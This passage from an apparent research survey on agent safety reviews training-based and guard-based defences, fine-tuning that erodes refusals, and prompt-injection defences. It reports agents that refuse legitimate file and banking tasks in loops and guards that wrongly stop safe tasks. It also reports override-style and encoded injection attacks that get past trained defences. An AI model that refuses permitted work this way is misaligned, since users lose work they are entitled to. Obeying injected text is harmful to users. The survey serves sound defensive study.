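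Plaut trained each model on 72 tasks and tested it on the other 72. Three random seeds gave three different splits. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored the training data separately. When a model was trained on one evaluator's scores, the other evaluator always judged its test results, so the model couldn't do well just by fitting one evaluator's scoring habits.

Before this training, the four models averaged about 1.3 for safety and 2.2 for helpfulness. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed a new metformin dose and overwrote the patient's existing order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which raised its safety score on the task from 1 to 3 and lowered its helpfulness score from 3 to 2.

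Safety training made the models much safer on the unseen tasks, so they had learned more than the right answers to the 72 training requests. But Plaut split the benchmark by task, not by tool, so the test may have included some tools the models had already seen in training.

### New tools

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that AgentAlign training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful multi-step tasks, carries over to unfamiliar tools. They tested three models on malicious requests from ToolSword, a separate benchmark. After training, refusals rose from 58.2% to 100% for Ministral, from 90.9% to 98.2% for Functionary and from 96.4% to 98.2% for Qwen.

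Only Ministral had much room to improve. Most of the ToolSword requests ask for harmful information and come from older chatbot tests, so ordinary safety training already covers them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 55 requests, which would make Qwen's gain a single request. A model that only reacted to alarming keywords might also do well on this test.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* reports a broader test. Its method, MOSAIC, uses preferences between pairs of trajectories to train an agent to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the paper reports that MOSAIC reduced harmful behaviour across three models, by 50% in the best case, with no loss on harmless tasks.

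Fixed rules don't cover new tools until someone extends them. For example, a rule that checks payments made through one bank's tool won't check payments made through another bank's tool.

### A new safety policy

Training-free guards have their clearest advantage when the policy changes, because a developer can immediately edit a rule, a safety prompt or an example bank like kNNGuard's. However, the edit covers only what somebody wrote or collected.

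A model may also follow a written policy less reliably than one it has learned through training. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on chatbots. Its training method needs only the text of the policy. A strong language model writes requests that would violate the policy, and the software keeps those on which the policy changes the chatbot's behaviour most. Training then moves the chatbot's word probabilities towards those of a copy that is given the policy, until the chatbot behaves as if it had been given the policy too.

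The table shows average unsafe-answer rates across four tests, and scores on XSTest, where a higher score means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | Unsafe, no policy | Unsafe, policy in prompt | Unsafe, policy trained in | XSTest, no policy | XSTest, policy in prompt | XSTest, policy trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 92.0 | 68.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 94.4 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
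| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 96.4 | 82.4 | 90.4 |

Training did better than putting the policy in the prompt on both measures for every model. Almost all of the safety difference came from jailbreaks. On openly harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time with either method. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the rate was 33.3% with the policy in the prompt and 12.4% after training.

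These results come from tests on chatbots, and most of the harms tested were familiar. Qwen2.5-7B already refused nearly all the openly harmful requests without a policy, so the main tests don't show how well either approach teaches a rule that contradicts the model's existing behavior. Prompting also takes effect sooner than training, so developers could put a new policy in the prompt on the day they adopt it and train the model on it later.

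### Further training for helpfulness

Plaut's main question was whether safety would survive a second round of DPO that rewarded only helpfulness. The measure is persistence:

$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is a model trained only for safety, $H$ is one trained only for helpfulness, and $S,H$ is one trained for safety and then for helpfulness. Suppose their safety scores are 2.50, 1.50 and 2.34. Persistence is then (2.34 − 1.50)/(2.50 − 1.50), or 84%. If the helpfulness training had undone all the safety training, persistence would be 0%.

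Plaut calculated the persistence of helpfulness the same way, but with the order reversed. The table gives both measures at two values of $\beta$, the DPO setting that limits how far a model drifts from its starting point.

| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
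| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

On average, models kept 84% of their safety gain after helpfulness training, but safety training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain. DPO's reference model alone does not explain this. In the second round, the reference was the safety-trained model, which holds the new model close to safe behaviour, but the first round had the same kind of constraint and still changed the models far more.

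Plaut concedes another possible explanation, that the helpfulness training was weak. This would account for both halves of the table, because weak helpfulness training would leave safety intact when it came second and be easy to overwrite when it came first. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but has not ruled it out.

These results also suggest that if safety training makes an agent too cautious, later helpfulness training will do little to correct the problem.

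### Safety and helpfulness on one line

Plaut also measured how much each trained model's safety and helpfulness had changed from its starting point. Models that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$).

Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across the training trajectories ($R^2$ = 0.01), so the training data did not make this trade-off inevitable. Some models did well on both, including GPT-5.1, which averaged about 2.4 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. An agent can often earn full marks on both by using its tools to find a safe approach before it acts.

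Training on both goals at once, by ranking trajectories on the average of the two scores, only produced another point on the same line. A shortage of data may explain this. Few pairs differed by two points on the average, so the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, and Plaut made three training passes over them to compensate. The experiments took about 400 processor-days in total. They cover one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models, so the line may not hold in other settings.

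### Ordinary agent training can erode safety

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples of agents completing ordinary tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that this can make the agent more dangerous. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmless web tasks, its success rate on WebArena-Lite, a test of ordinary web tasks, rose by 20 percentage points. The share of harmful web tasks it completed rose by 38 points, from 23.8% to 61.9%.

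In the published version, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) report a smaller rise in harmful tasks, from 32.9% to 64.4%, although their introduction still gives the older figure. The table shows the published rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
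| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks, but this isn't always because it lost its safety training. An agent that can barely use a website will fail at most harmful tasks there too, so it can complete more of them simply by becoming more capable. This probably explains the increase for GLM and Qwen, since after web training GLM refused no less often and Qwen refused more often. Llama's result on code is the strongest evidence that further training weakened safety. Llama became no better at the ordinary tasks, yet it refused far fewer harmful ones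 and completed many more.

### PING, a remedy at run time

Hahm and colleagues traced the lost refusals to the first words of a response. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". On a task to buy cocaine, the model had a 77% probability of starting its response with "I". After fine-tuning, it had a 99% probability of starting with the symbol that opens the agent's usual note about what to click next, which left almost no chance of a refusal.

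Forcing the agent to begin every response with "I can't" made it refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, PING (Prefix INjection Guard), searches for a better opening:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o writes five candidate prefixes, for example a sentence about helping with safe tasks and refusing harmful ones.
2. The software puts each prefix at the start of the agent's response and lets the agent continue, on a small set of harmful and harmless tasks.
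3. Each prefix scores the share of harmful tasks refused plus the share of harmless tasks not refused.
4. If the best score is high enough, the best prefixes go back to the language model as examples for the next round.
5. After 20 rounds, the highest-scoring of the 100 prefixes becomes the guard.

PING changes no weights, so it is a training-free guard in the strict sense. In the published results, it raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66 percentage points on the web and 45 on code, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. With Llama as the web agent, a prefix on the response produced refusals 79.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for text optimized in the same way but added to the user's prompt.

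This suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the refusals without destroying the model's ability to recognize harm. Hahm and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Shifting the fine-tuned agent's activations along this direction raised refusals on the web tasks from 0% to 95.9%, which supports the same conclusion.

The search used only seven harmful and seven harmless tasks for the web agents, all from the same benchmark as the safety test, so it is uncertain how well a chosen prefix works on very different tasks. But a developer can easily repeat the search whenever the agent or its tasks change.

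### Why the two studies differ

Plaut tested different kinds of harm from Hahm and colleagues. In Hahm and colleagues' tests, the user wants something harmful, so the agent has to refuse, and training on examples in which the agent always complies works directly against refusal. In most of Plaut's tasks, the user wants something legitimate, and a careful agent can check a file or ask a question and still be useful. Plaut suggests that this overlap between safe and helpful behaviour may explain why the protection persisted.

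The starting models differed as well. Plaut began helpfulness training with models that had just been trained for safety on agent tasks. Hahm and colleagues' models had only their developers' general safety training, and most refused few harmful agent tasks even before fine-tuning.

The later training in Plaut's study was also less disruptive. The helpfulness pairs came from the same 72 tasks as the safety pairs, and many of the preferred trajectories were safe as well as helpful. DPO also kept the model close to its safe starting point. Hahm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, which taught the model a new response format and did not constrain it to stay close to its starting point.

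Neither study separates these explanations. A good test would give an agent Plaut's safety training and then fine-tune it on ordinary web tasks. Until someone does this, the 84% is a poor guide to how much protection would remain after a company trained its agent in bookkeeping. A cautious developer would do the safety training last, or repeat the safety tests after every later round of training.

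### Why some safety behaviour lasts

How an agent learns to refuse may also affect whether its protection lasts. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models easily learn and forget stock refusals because these have little connection to the request. About half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Models learned a fixed refusal within roughly 100 training steps, about as quickly as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence.

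The researchers' alternative, NEST, trains on responses that fit the request. For supervised fine-tuning, the target response is a language model's explanation of how and why each request is harmful. For DPO, NEST samples 50 responses from the model being trained and uses one that is both safe and helpful as the preferred response. The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbots on harmless instructions and measured how often the chatbots gave harmful answers.

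| Chatbot and method | Safety examples | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | Ordinary pairs | 0.1% | 75.4% |
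| Mistral-7B, DPO | NEST | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, DPO | Ordinary pairs | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, DPO | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |

After further training on harmless data, chatbots trained with NEST always gave fewer harmful answers than those trained with ordinary pairs, but only Llama clearly kept more of its safety. Vicuna's rate of harmful answers rose by 41 points with ordinary pairs and 42 with NEST, so NEST's final advantage on Vicuna came entirely from a lower starting rate. Every chatbot lost much of its safety. DPO had almost eliminated harmful answers from Mistral, but after the harmless training Mistral gave them in more than 70% of cases.

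If the same explanation holds for agents, it would fit Plaut's results, since asking which dose of metformin to give is closely tied to the request. It would also be a reason for concern about Halloran's DPO data, in which the preferred response to every harmful request was a fixed refusal. Nobody has tested how long the effect of that training lasts.

### Guards that lose their protection

Training an agent further does not change a separate guard, but it can leave the guard with more harmful tasks to catch. If a guard missed a tenth of the harmful code tasks that Llama would complete, fine-tuning Llama would raise the share of harmful code tasks completed despite the guard from 4.3% to 6.6%.

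Fine-tuning a trained guard for a particular domain can also weaken its protection. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples, then gave each 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%, but LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%.

These figures come from only 20 prompts, so each prompt shifts a result by five percentage points. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for keywords, which probably works poorly for guards, because they label requests rather than apologize for declining them. LlamaGuard's original 5% more likely reflects this problem than a useless guard. In a larger test of WildGuard, with another model as judge, protection declined less, with attack success rising from 9.2% to 17.1%.

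The training data also represented a specialist domain poorly. It came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, so it taught the guards to answer requests rather than judge them. A hospital would more sensibly fine-tune its guard on medical requests labelled safe or unsafe, which might do much less damage.

Hossain and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

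$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\left\|F_\ell\odot U_\ell\left(h_\ell-h_\ell^{0}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the guard's activation at layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^0$ is the original guard's activation for the same prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of harmful and harmless prompts. $U_\ell$ keeps only the directions that best separate the two kinds of prompt, so the guard can change freely in other directions. $F_\ell$ gives more weight to the directions that matter most. The penalty strength $\lambda$ rises when the new training conflicts with the penalty.

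With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning, and attack success against WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't need a specialist guard can more simply leave the guard's weights unchanged and put the domain's requirements in fixed rules beside it.

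## What each approach does to task completion and speed

Training can change how an agent handles ordinary tasks, while a guard takes time to run and may block steps that the task needs. Completion and speed are also linked, because an agent that fails a task takes longer if it gets stuck and less time if it gives up early.

### Trained agents that fail at the first step

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that training a model to resist prompt injection breaks its ability to work as an agent. They ran unmodified and defence-trained models on AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks, allowing each agent up to ten steps. To test whether suspicious wording alone would disturb the agents, they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. The first step comes before any tool output, so a failure there can't be a reaction to those phrases.

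The defences were StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. An "unusable" step in the table is one that the software could not read as a tool call.

| Model | Defence | First step valid | First step refused | First step unusable | Tasks completed | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
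| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The worst result came from Mistral-7B trained with SecAlign, which completed one of 97 tasks, while the unmodified model completed about half.

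### How one refusal becomes a loop

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer, but an agent's wrong refusal can use up all its remaining steps. The agent's harness usually treats a refusal as a recoverable error. It adds a message that the last attempt failed and a different approach is needed, then runs the model again on the same task with the refusal included in the input. If the model refuses again, the harness repeats the process.

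In one example, the agent had to find a quarterly report in a documents folder. The unmodified Llama model listed the folder and answered in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it could not interact with file systems, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. It kept refusing until the tenth step.

A loop can also start in the middle of a task. When a user asked the agent to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if the balance was above $1,000, SecAlign on Mistral checked the balance ($1,247.50) and then wrote nine times that it could not proceed with financial transactions. This kind of failure must have been common, because the model made a valid first step in 52 tasks but completed only one.

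Retries fail this badly only when each attempt is likely to repeat the last one. If every retry had an independent 20% chance of success, an agent that refused at the first step would be stuck after nine retries only 13% of the time ($0.8^9$). Li and Zhao always took the model's most probable output, which makes repetition more likely.

More informative feedback may help. TRIAD, the guard that gives an agent feedback on what to fix, returned a revision request in 1,885 of 12,075 checks. Sun and colleagues report that one more revision settled 93.4% of those cases, although some of them ended in a refusal.

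Loops also make a trained agent slower, even though each step takes no longer than before. Li and Zhao report that SecAlign raised the average run from 5.3 to 7.8 steps on Llama and from 6.1 to 9.9 on Mistral. Most of their averages do not match their own breakdown of runs by length, but the breakdown also implies an increase on Llama, from about 3.4 to 4.8 steps for the unmodified model to about 5.4 to 6.5 with SecAlign.

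### What counts as completing a task

StruQ completed 80.4% of the tasks on Llama even though its first step failed in more than three-quarters of them, partly because retries often worked. The first step failed in 75 tasks, but only 19 tasks ran out of steps, so at least 56 of those 75 still finished. Li and Zhao's claim that retries fail again in the same way therefore does not hold for this model.

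The other part is probably how completed tasks were counted. The paper defines a completed task as one that ends with a correct result. But in every row of the table, the completed tasks and those that ran out of steps add up to 100%. That would mean no agent ever finished with a wrong answer, which is hard to believe of small models.

The StruQ runs on Llama also cast doubt on the figures. Of the 97 runs, 40 finished within two steps, but only 22 began with a valid step. Unless the step count leaves out failed attempts, at least 18 runs failed at the first step and ended at the second, without the agent ever reading a tool's output. The figures probably show how often an agent finished, whether or not it did the task correctly.

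Utility is much lower under the stricter scoring in AttriGuard's tests on AgentDojo, where SecAlign cut this model's utility from 35.3% to 23.5%. That is a loss of about a third, compared with about a quarter in Li and Zhao's test. Both tests show that SecAlign makes this model a substantially worse agent, even if Li and Zhao's 86.6% starting point is too high.

### Whether defence training breaks agents in general

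Meta SecAlign is the clearest exception to Li and Zhao's general claim. It finished 83 of the 97 tasks, one fewer than the unmodified Llama-3-8B, and almost all its first steps were valid. However, Meta SecAlign starts from Llama-3.1-8B, and the study gives no completion rate for that model without the defence. A stronger base model could mask some damage from the training, but not a collapse like the one on Mistral unless it was extraordinarily good.

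Meta SecAlign finished 89.7% of the tasks when Li and Zhao put every tool output, hostile or not, into the separate input role it expects. A developer can do the same without knowing which outputs are hostile, because a harness can always identify text that came from a tool. Li and Zhao still consider the role impractical because they think a developer must already know which text is hostile to label it, but this objection applies better to hostile text that a user pastes into a message.

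They also fault Meta SecAlign for never warning about the suspicious phrases, but an agent trained to ignore such phrases and continue with the task would give no warning. The test doesn't measure whether the agent obeyed any of the phrases.

The difference between the two versions of SecAlign may come from the preferred responses used in training. Li and Zhao describe a training example in which the user asks for the contents of a file, which include an order to delete all files. The preferred response declines to follow the order and warns about the file, but does not list the contents. In the original SecAlign, the preferred response carries out the user's request. If Li and Zhao's example is typical of their data, they trained their model to refuse, which may explain why they found that it refused too much.

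That can't be the whole explanation, because SecAlign's developers also found that their original recipe badly damaged agents, and they changed it for that reason. The results support the conclusion that some kinds of defence training break small agents and that a chatbot test will not reveal the damage, which is narrower than the paper's title. Plaut found that preference training for caution also reduces helpfulness, but an agent that stops to ask for a missing dose is still working on the task.

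### Keyword shortcuts

Li and Zhao think the failures all happen because training teaches a model to react to certain words instead of understanding a threat. They tested this with 289 attacks and 61 harmless passages of technical documentation. StruQ on Llama refused 43 of the harmless passages, including one on how to "ignore" whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign on Llama refused one of the 30 passages that used such words in an ordinary context, but 14 of the 31 that used them in discussing security, such as advice on bypassing certificate checks in a development environment.

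These models seem to react to wording, but the attacks are less convincing evidence of this, because some contain the kind of phrase that should trigger a keyword reaction. Attacks that tried to override the instructions still got past StruQ 68% of the time and SecAlign 75% of the time, not much less than attacks hidden in an encoding such as Base64, at 86% and 81%.

On the same test, the unmodified Llama refused 82.7% of the attacks and the SecAlign version refused 26.7%. But Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 attacks because an unmodified model had refused them and a trained one had not. Those 160 make up 55% of the set, close to the 56-point drop in refusals, so the result is weak evidence that training made the models less secure. Li and Zhao chose the harmless passages in a similar way, to capture cases that only the trained models refused. They say the set is for studying kinds of failure,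 not for estimating how well a defence performs overall.

SecAlign was also never meant to stop many of these attacks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a user account as part of a supposed quality test. SecAlign trains a model to obey the user over outside text, which gives the model no particular reason to refuse this request.

Meta SecAlign's false-refusal rate of 0.2% can't come from the 61-passage test that produced SecAlign's 24.6% and StruQ's 70.5%, because one refusal there would be 1.6%. The figure matches a separate set of 1,000 prompts, 500 of them harmless, so 0.2% means one false refusal and the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B's 0.6% means three. Both rates are low, but they can't be compared with SecAlign's and StruQ's, because the 61 passages were selected to be difficult.

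### What guards do to completion

A guard reduces task completion more simply, by stopping safe tasks. Wang and colleagues tested six guards on the same household agent and also gave it 300 safe tasks. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o as the planner. The last column shows the share of hazardous instructions disguised with jailbreaks that ended in harm.

| Guard | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed | Attacks ending in harm |
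|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard, reads the plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama Guard, reads the plan and an image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 34.1% |
| EMBGuard, reads the plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| EMBGuard, reads the plan and an image | 19.4% | 50.5% | 31.2% |
| RoboSafe (rules written by a language model) | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

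If a guard stops a fraction $f$ of safe tasks at random, and the agent alone would complete a fraction $c$, the guarded agent should complete:

$$c(1-f)$$

For Llama Guard reading the plan, the formula gives 0.648 × (1 − 0.217), or 50.7%, close to the measured 53.0%. False alarms therefore account for nearly all of the lost tasks. With RoboSafe, the agent completed more tasks than the formula predicts, probably because RoboSafe can correct an action instead of ending the run, but it still completed very few.

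Giving both trained guards an image of the room made them stop fewer safe tasks but also let more attacks through. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous instruction look harmless.

A guard can also stop more safe tasks when it checks later in the process. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the instruction and 18.4% when it checked the finished plan. A list of low-level actions may look more alarming than the request behind it. Prompt-injection filters can reduce task completion too, as PIGuard did on AgentDojo.

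### How long guards take

The table lists the delay each guard adds. The units and hardware differ across rows, so a smaller number does not always mean a faster guard.

| Guard | Added time | Unit | Hardware for the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 0.60 s | Tool call | Not stated |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | Step | One A40 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.15 s | Step | One A40 |
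| TRIAD | 5.10 s, including revisions | Step | One A100 |
| AgentSpec | 0.00 s | Household task | Not stated |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | 0.12–0.60 s | Household task | Not stated |
| RoboGuard | 7.59 s | Household task | Not stated |
| MADRA | 9.72 s | Household task | Not stated |
| RoboSafe | 22.81 s | Household task | Not stated |

How much a guard's delay matters depends on how fast the agent itself runs. StepGuard's checks took a total of 2.53 seconds per AgentDojo task, or 7.24% of the total time. Safety Sentry added 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds taken by the agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. TRIAD raised the average step time from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, a nearly fourfold increase, and the slowest step took 27.54 seconds.

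How much a household guard delays the agent depends on how the guard makes decisions. AgentSpec checks text and object states against prewritten rules, which takes almost no time. Llama Guard and EMBGuard run one small model per check. RoboGuard also enforces rules, but it is slower than AgentSpec because a language model first has to adapt them to the room. MADRA's debate needs several model calls, and RoboSafe has a language model reason about every action before it runs.

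### What determines the delay

The number of checks is the most obvious factor in a guard's total delay. ShieldAgent-THU, another trained guard that Zheng and colleagues timed, took 0.90 seconds per call, about 50% longer than StepGuard. It also made more checks per task (5.86, compared with 4.22), so its total delay was 5.25 seconds, about twice StepGuard's. A guard that blocks more calls may have to make more checks, because the agent proposes a new call after each block.

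A guard's speed often depends more on the length of its answer than on the size of its model. Safety Sentry has half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but took ten times as long on the same processor, because it wrote 78 tokens per check compared with Llama Guard's three. Chen and colleagues defend the extra time because Safety Sentry also gives a reason, which a person would otherwise have to work out, and, when needed, a question for the user.

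A developer could recover some of that time by having the harness release an approved call as soon as the decision appears, since Safety Sentry writes its reasoning, then the decision, then the explanation.

Hardware and serving software can outweigh both factors. StepGuard generated 195.5 tokens in 0.60 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per token, while Safety Sentry took about 20 milliseconds per token. Both have four billion parameters, so most of that difference must come from how the researchers ran them. StepGuard's lower figure in the table therefore doesn't show that its design is more efficient.

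A guard that reads the whole history adds more delay as a task goes on, because it has more to process at every step. Sun and colleagues found that TRIAD's longest delays usually came when the history was long and the agent had used all its revision attempts. The average delay on short tasks may therefore understate the delay on long ones.

### Running the guard beside the agent

A guard that runs alongside the agent adds no waiting time if it finishes first. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard for agents that browse the web. The guard and the agent receive each page at the same time. The guard checks the page's text and screenshot for injected instructions while the agent decides what to do, and the harness holds the agent's action until both have finished.

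If the agent takes $t_a$ seconds per step and the guard takes $t_g$, a guard that waits for the agent's proposal makes each step last $t_a+t_g$. In the parallel arrangement, a step lasts only as long as the slower of the two:

$$\max(t_a,t_g)$$

The larger version of WebAgentGuard took 3.24 seconds per action on one H200, and the smaller one took 2.15. The web agents took between 5.43 and 7.74 seconds per action, so on average both versions finished before the agent did. For an agent on GPT-4o, which took 6.03 seconds per action, ten actions would take about 60 seconds with the larger guard running in parallel and 93 seconds if it ran after each proposed action. The guard uses the same amount of computation in both cases.

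The parallel guard gains this speed by checking the page rather than the agent's proposed action. With the altered bill, it could detect the extra line but not whether the agent was about to obey it, so it would interrupt even an agent that was going to ignore the line and pay only the real bill. A trained agent that already resists most injections would face many of these unnecessary interruptions, so preference training combines less well with a parallel guard than with one that reads the proposed call.

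The harness asks the user before it ends a run that WebAgentGuard has flagged. On harmless tasks on a shopping site and a map site, the guard slightly reduced the task success rate. The drop was larger on the shopping site, where tasks take more steps. Letting the user approve a flagged page a single time recovered part of the loss. In attack tests on imitations of Amazon, Booking and the BBC, the guard cut attack success rates from as high as 96.5% to below 2%.

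### A ten-step task

The Safety Sentry measurements show how much the placement of checks affects speed. The agent alone takes 3.75 seconds per step, or 37.5 seconds for ten steps.

| When Safety Sentry checks | Guard time | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 s | 37.5 s | – |
| Once, at the start | 1.6 s | 39.1 s | 4% |
| Before two sensitive calls | 3.1 s | 40.6 s | 8% |
| Before every step | 15.7 s | 53.2 s | 42% |

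A single check at the start can catch an openly malicious request, but not the altered bill or a file emptied by mistake halfway through the task. The approach in the third row is often a better compromise for those dangers. The harness could skip the guard when the agent reads files and call it only before a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside the company. The developer must then correctly identify which tool calls are sensitive.

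Placement matters even more for slow guards. MADRA's 9.72-second debate may be tolerable once, before a robot starts a chore, but repeating it before each of ten actions would add more than a minute and a half. TRIAD checks every step by design, and at its average speeds it would lengthen a ten-step task from 19 seconds to 70.

When a guard asks the user a question, the wait for a reply can be longer than the guard's computation, and it can last an hour if the user is away. Safety Sentry asks about 5% of the actions that it should allow without asking. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one needless question is about 40% if the errors are independent. If the user takes a minute to answer each question, needless questions add an average of 30 seconds to a ten-action task, about twice the guard's own 15.7 seconds.

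### When a fast agent has only stopped early

Average times are misleading whenever a defence stops some of the tasks, because tasks that end early take little time and can make a guard appear to speed an agent up. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the household planner, the fastest guarded agent took 0.91 times as long as the unguarded one. Its guard was the version of Llama Guard that wrongly stopped 18.4% of safe tasks before the robot had moved.

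The effect is larger under attack, where stopping is the right result. When Llama Guard blocked a harmful instruction before planning, the run took 2% to 6% of the usual time. When it blocked the finished plan, the run took 30% to 88%, because planning was already complete. RoboSafe's blocked runs took 86% to 261% of the usual time because the robot had often carried out part of the plan. These figures are a good measure of how soon a guard steps in, but they are little help in estimating how much it delays legitimate work.

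Some prompt-injection defences in Wang, Li and colleagues' survey refused too early for the agent to finish complex tasks. A low running time or token count for such a defence is partly due to the agent leaving work undone.

A guard can lower the average run time just by stopping tasks early, so speed is better measured as total time divided by the number of completed tasks. Suppose an unguarded agent takes 60 seconds on each of 100 tasks and completes 90. A guard stops 30 of the tasks after six seconds, and the agent takes 66 seconds on each of the other 70 and completes 63. The average run time falls by 20%, to 48 seconds, but the time per completed task rises from 67 seconds to 76, and users have to do 27 more tasks themselves.

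The same correction matters for trained agents, but in the opposite direction. SecAlign on Mistral used nearly all of its ten allowed steps on nearly every task, so its 97 runs took about 960 model calls, and it finished one task. The unmodified model finished 49 tasks with about 600 calls, based on Li and Zhao's average. Meta SecAlign finished 83 tasks with about 530 calls and took no extra time per step.
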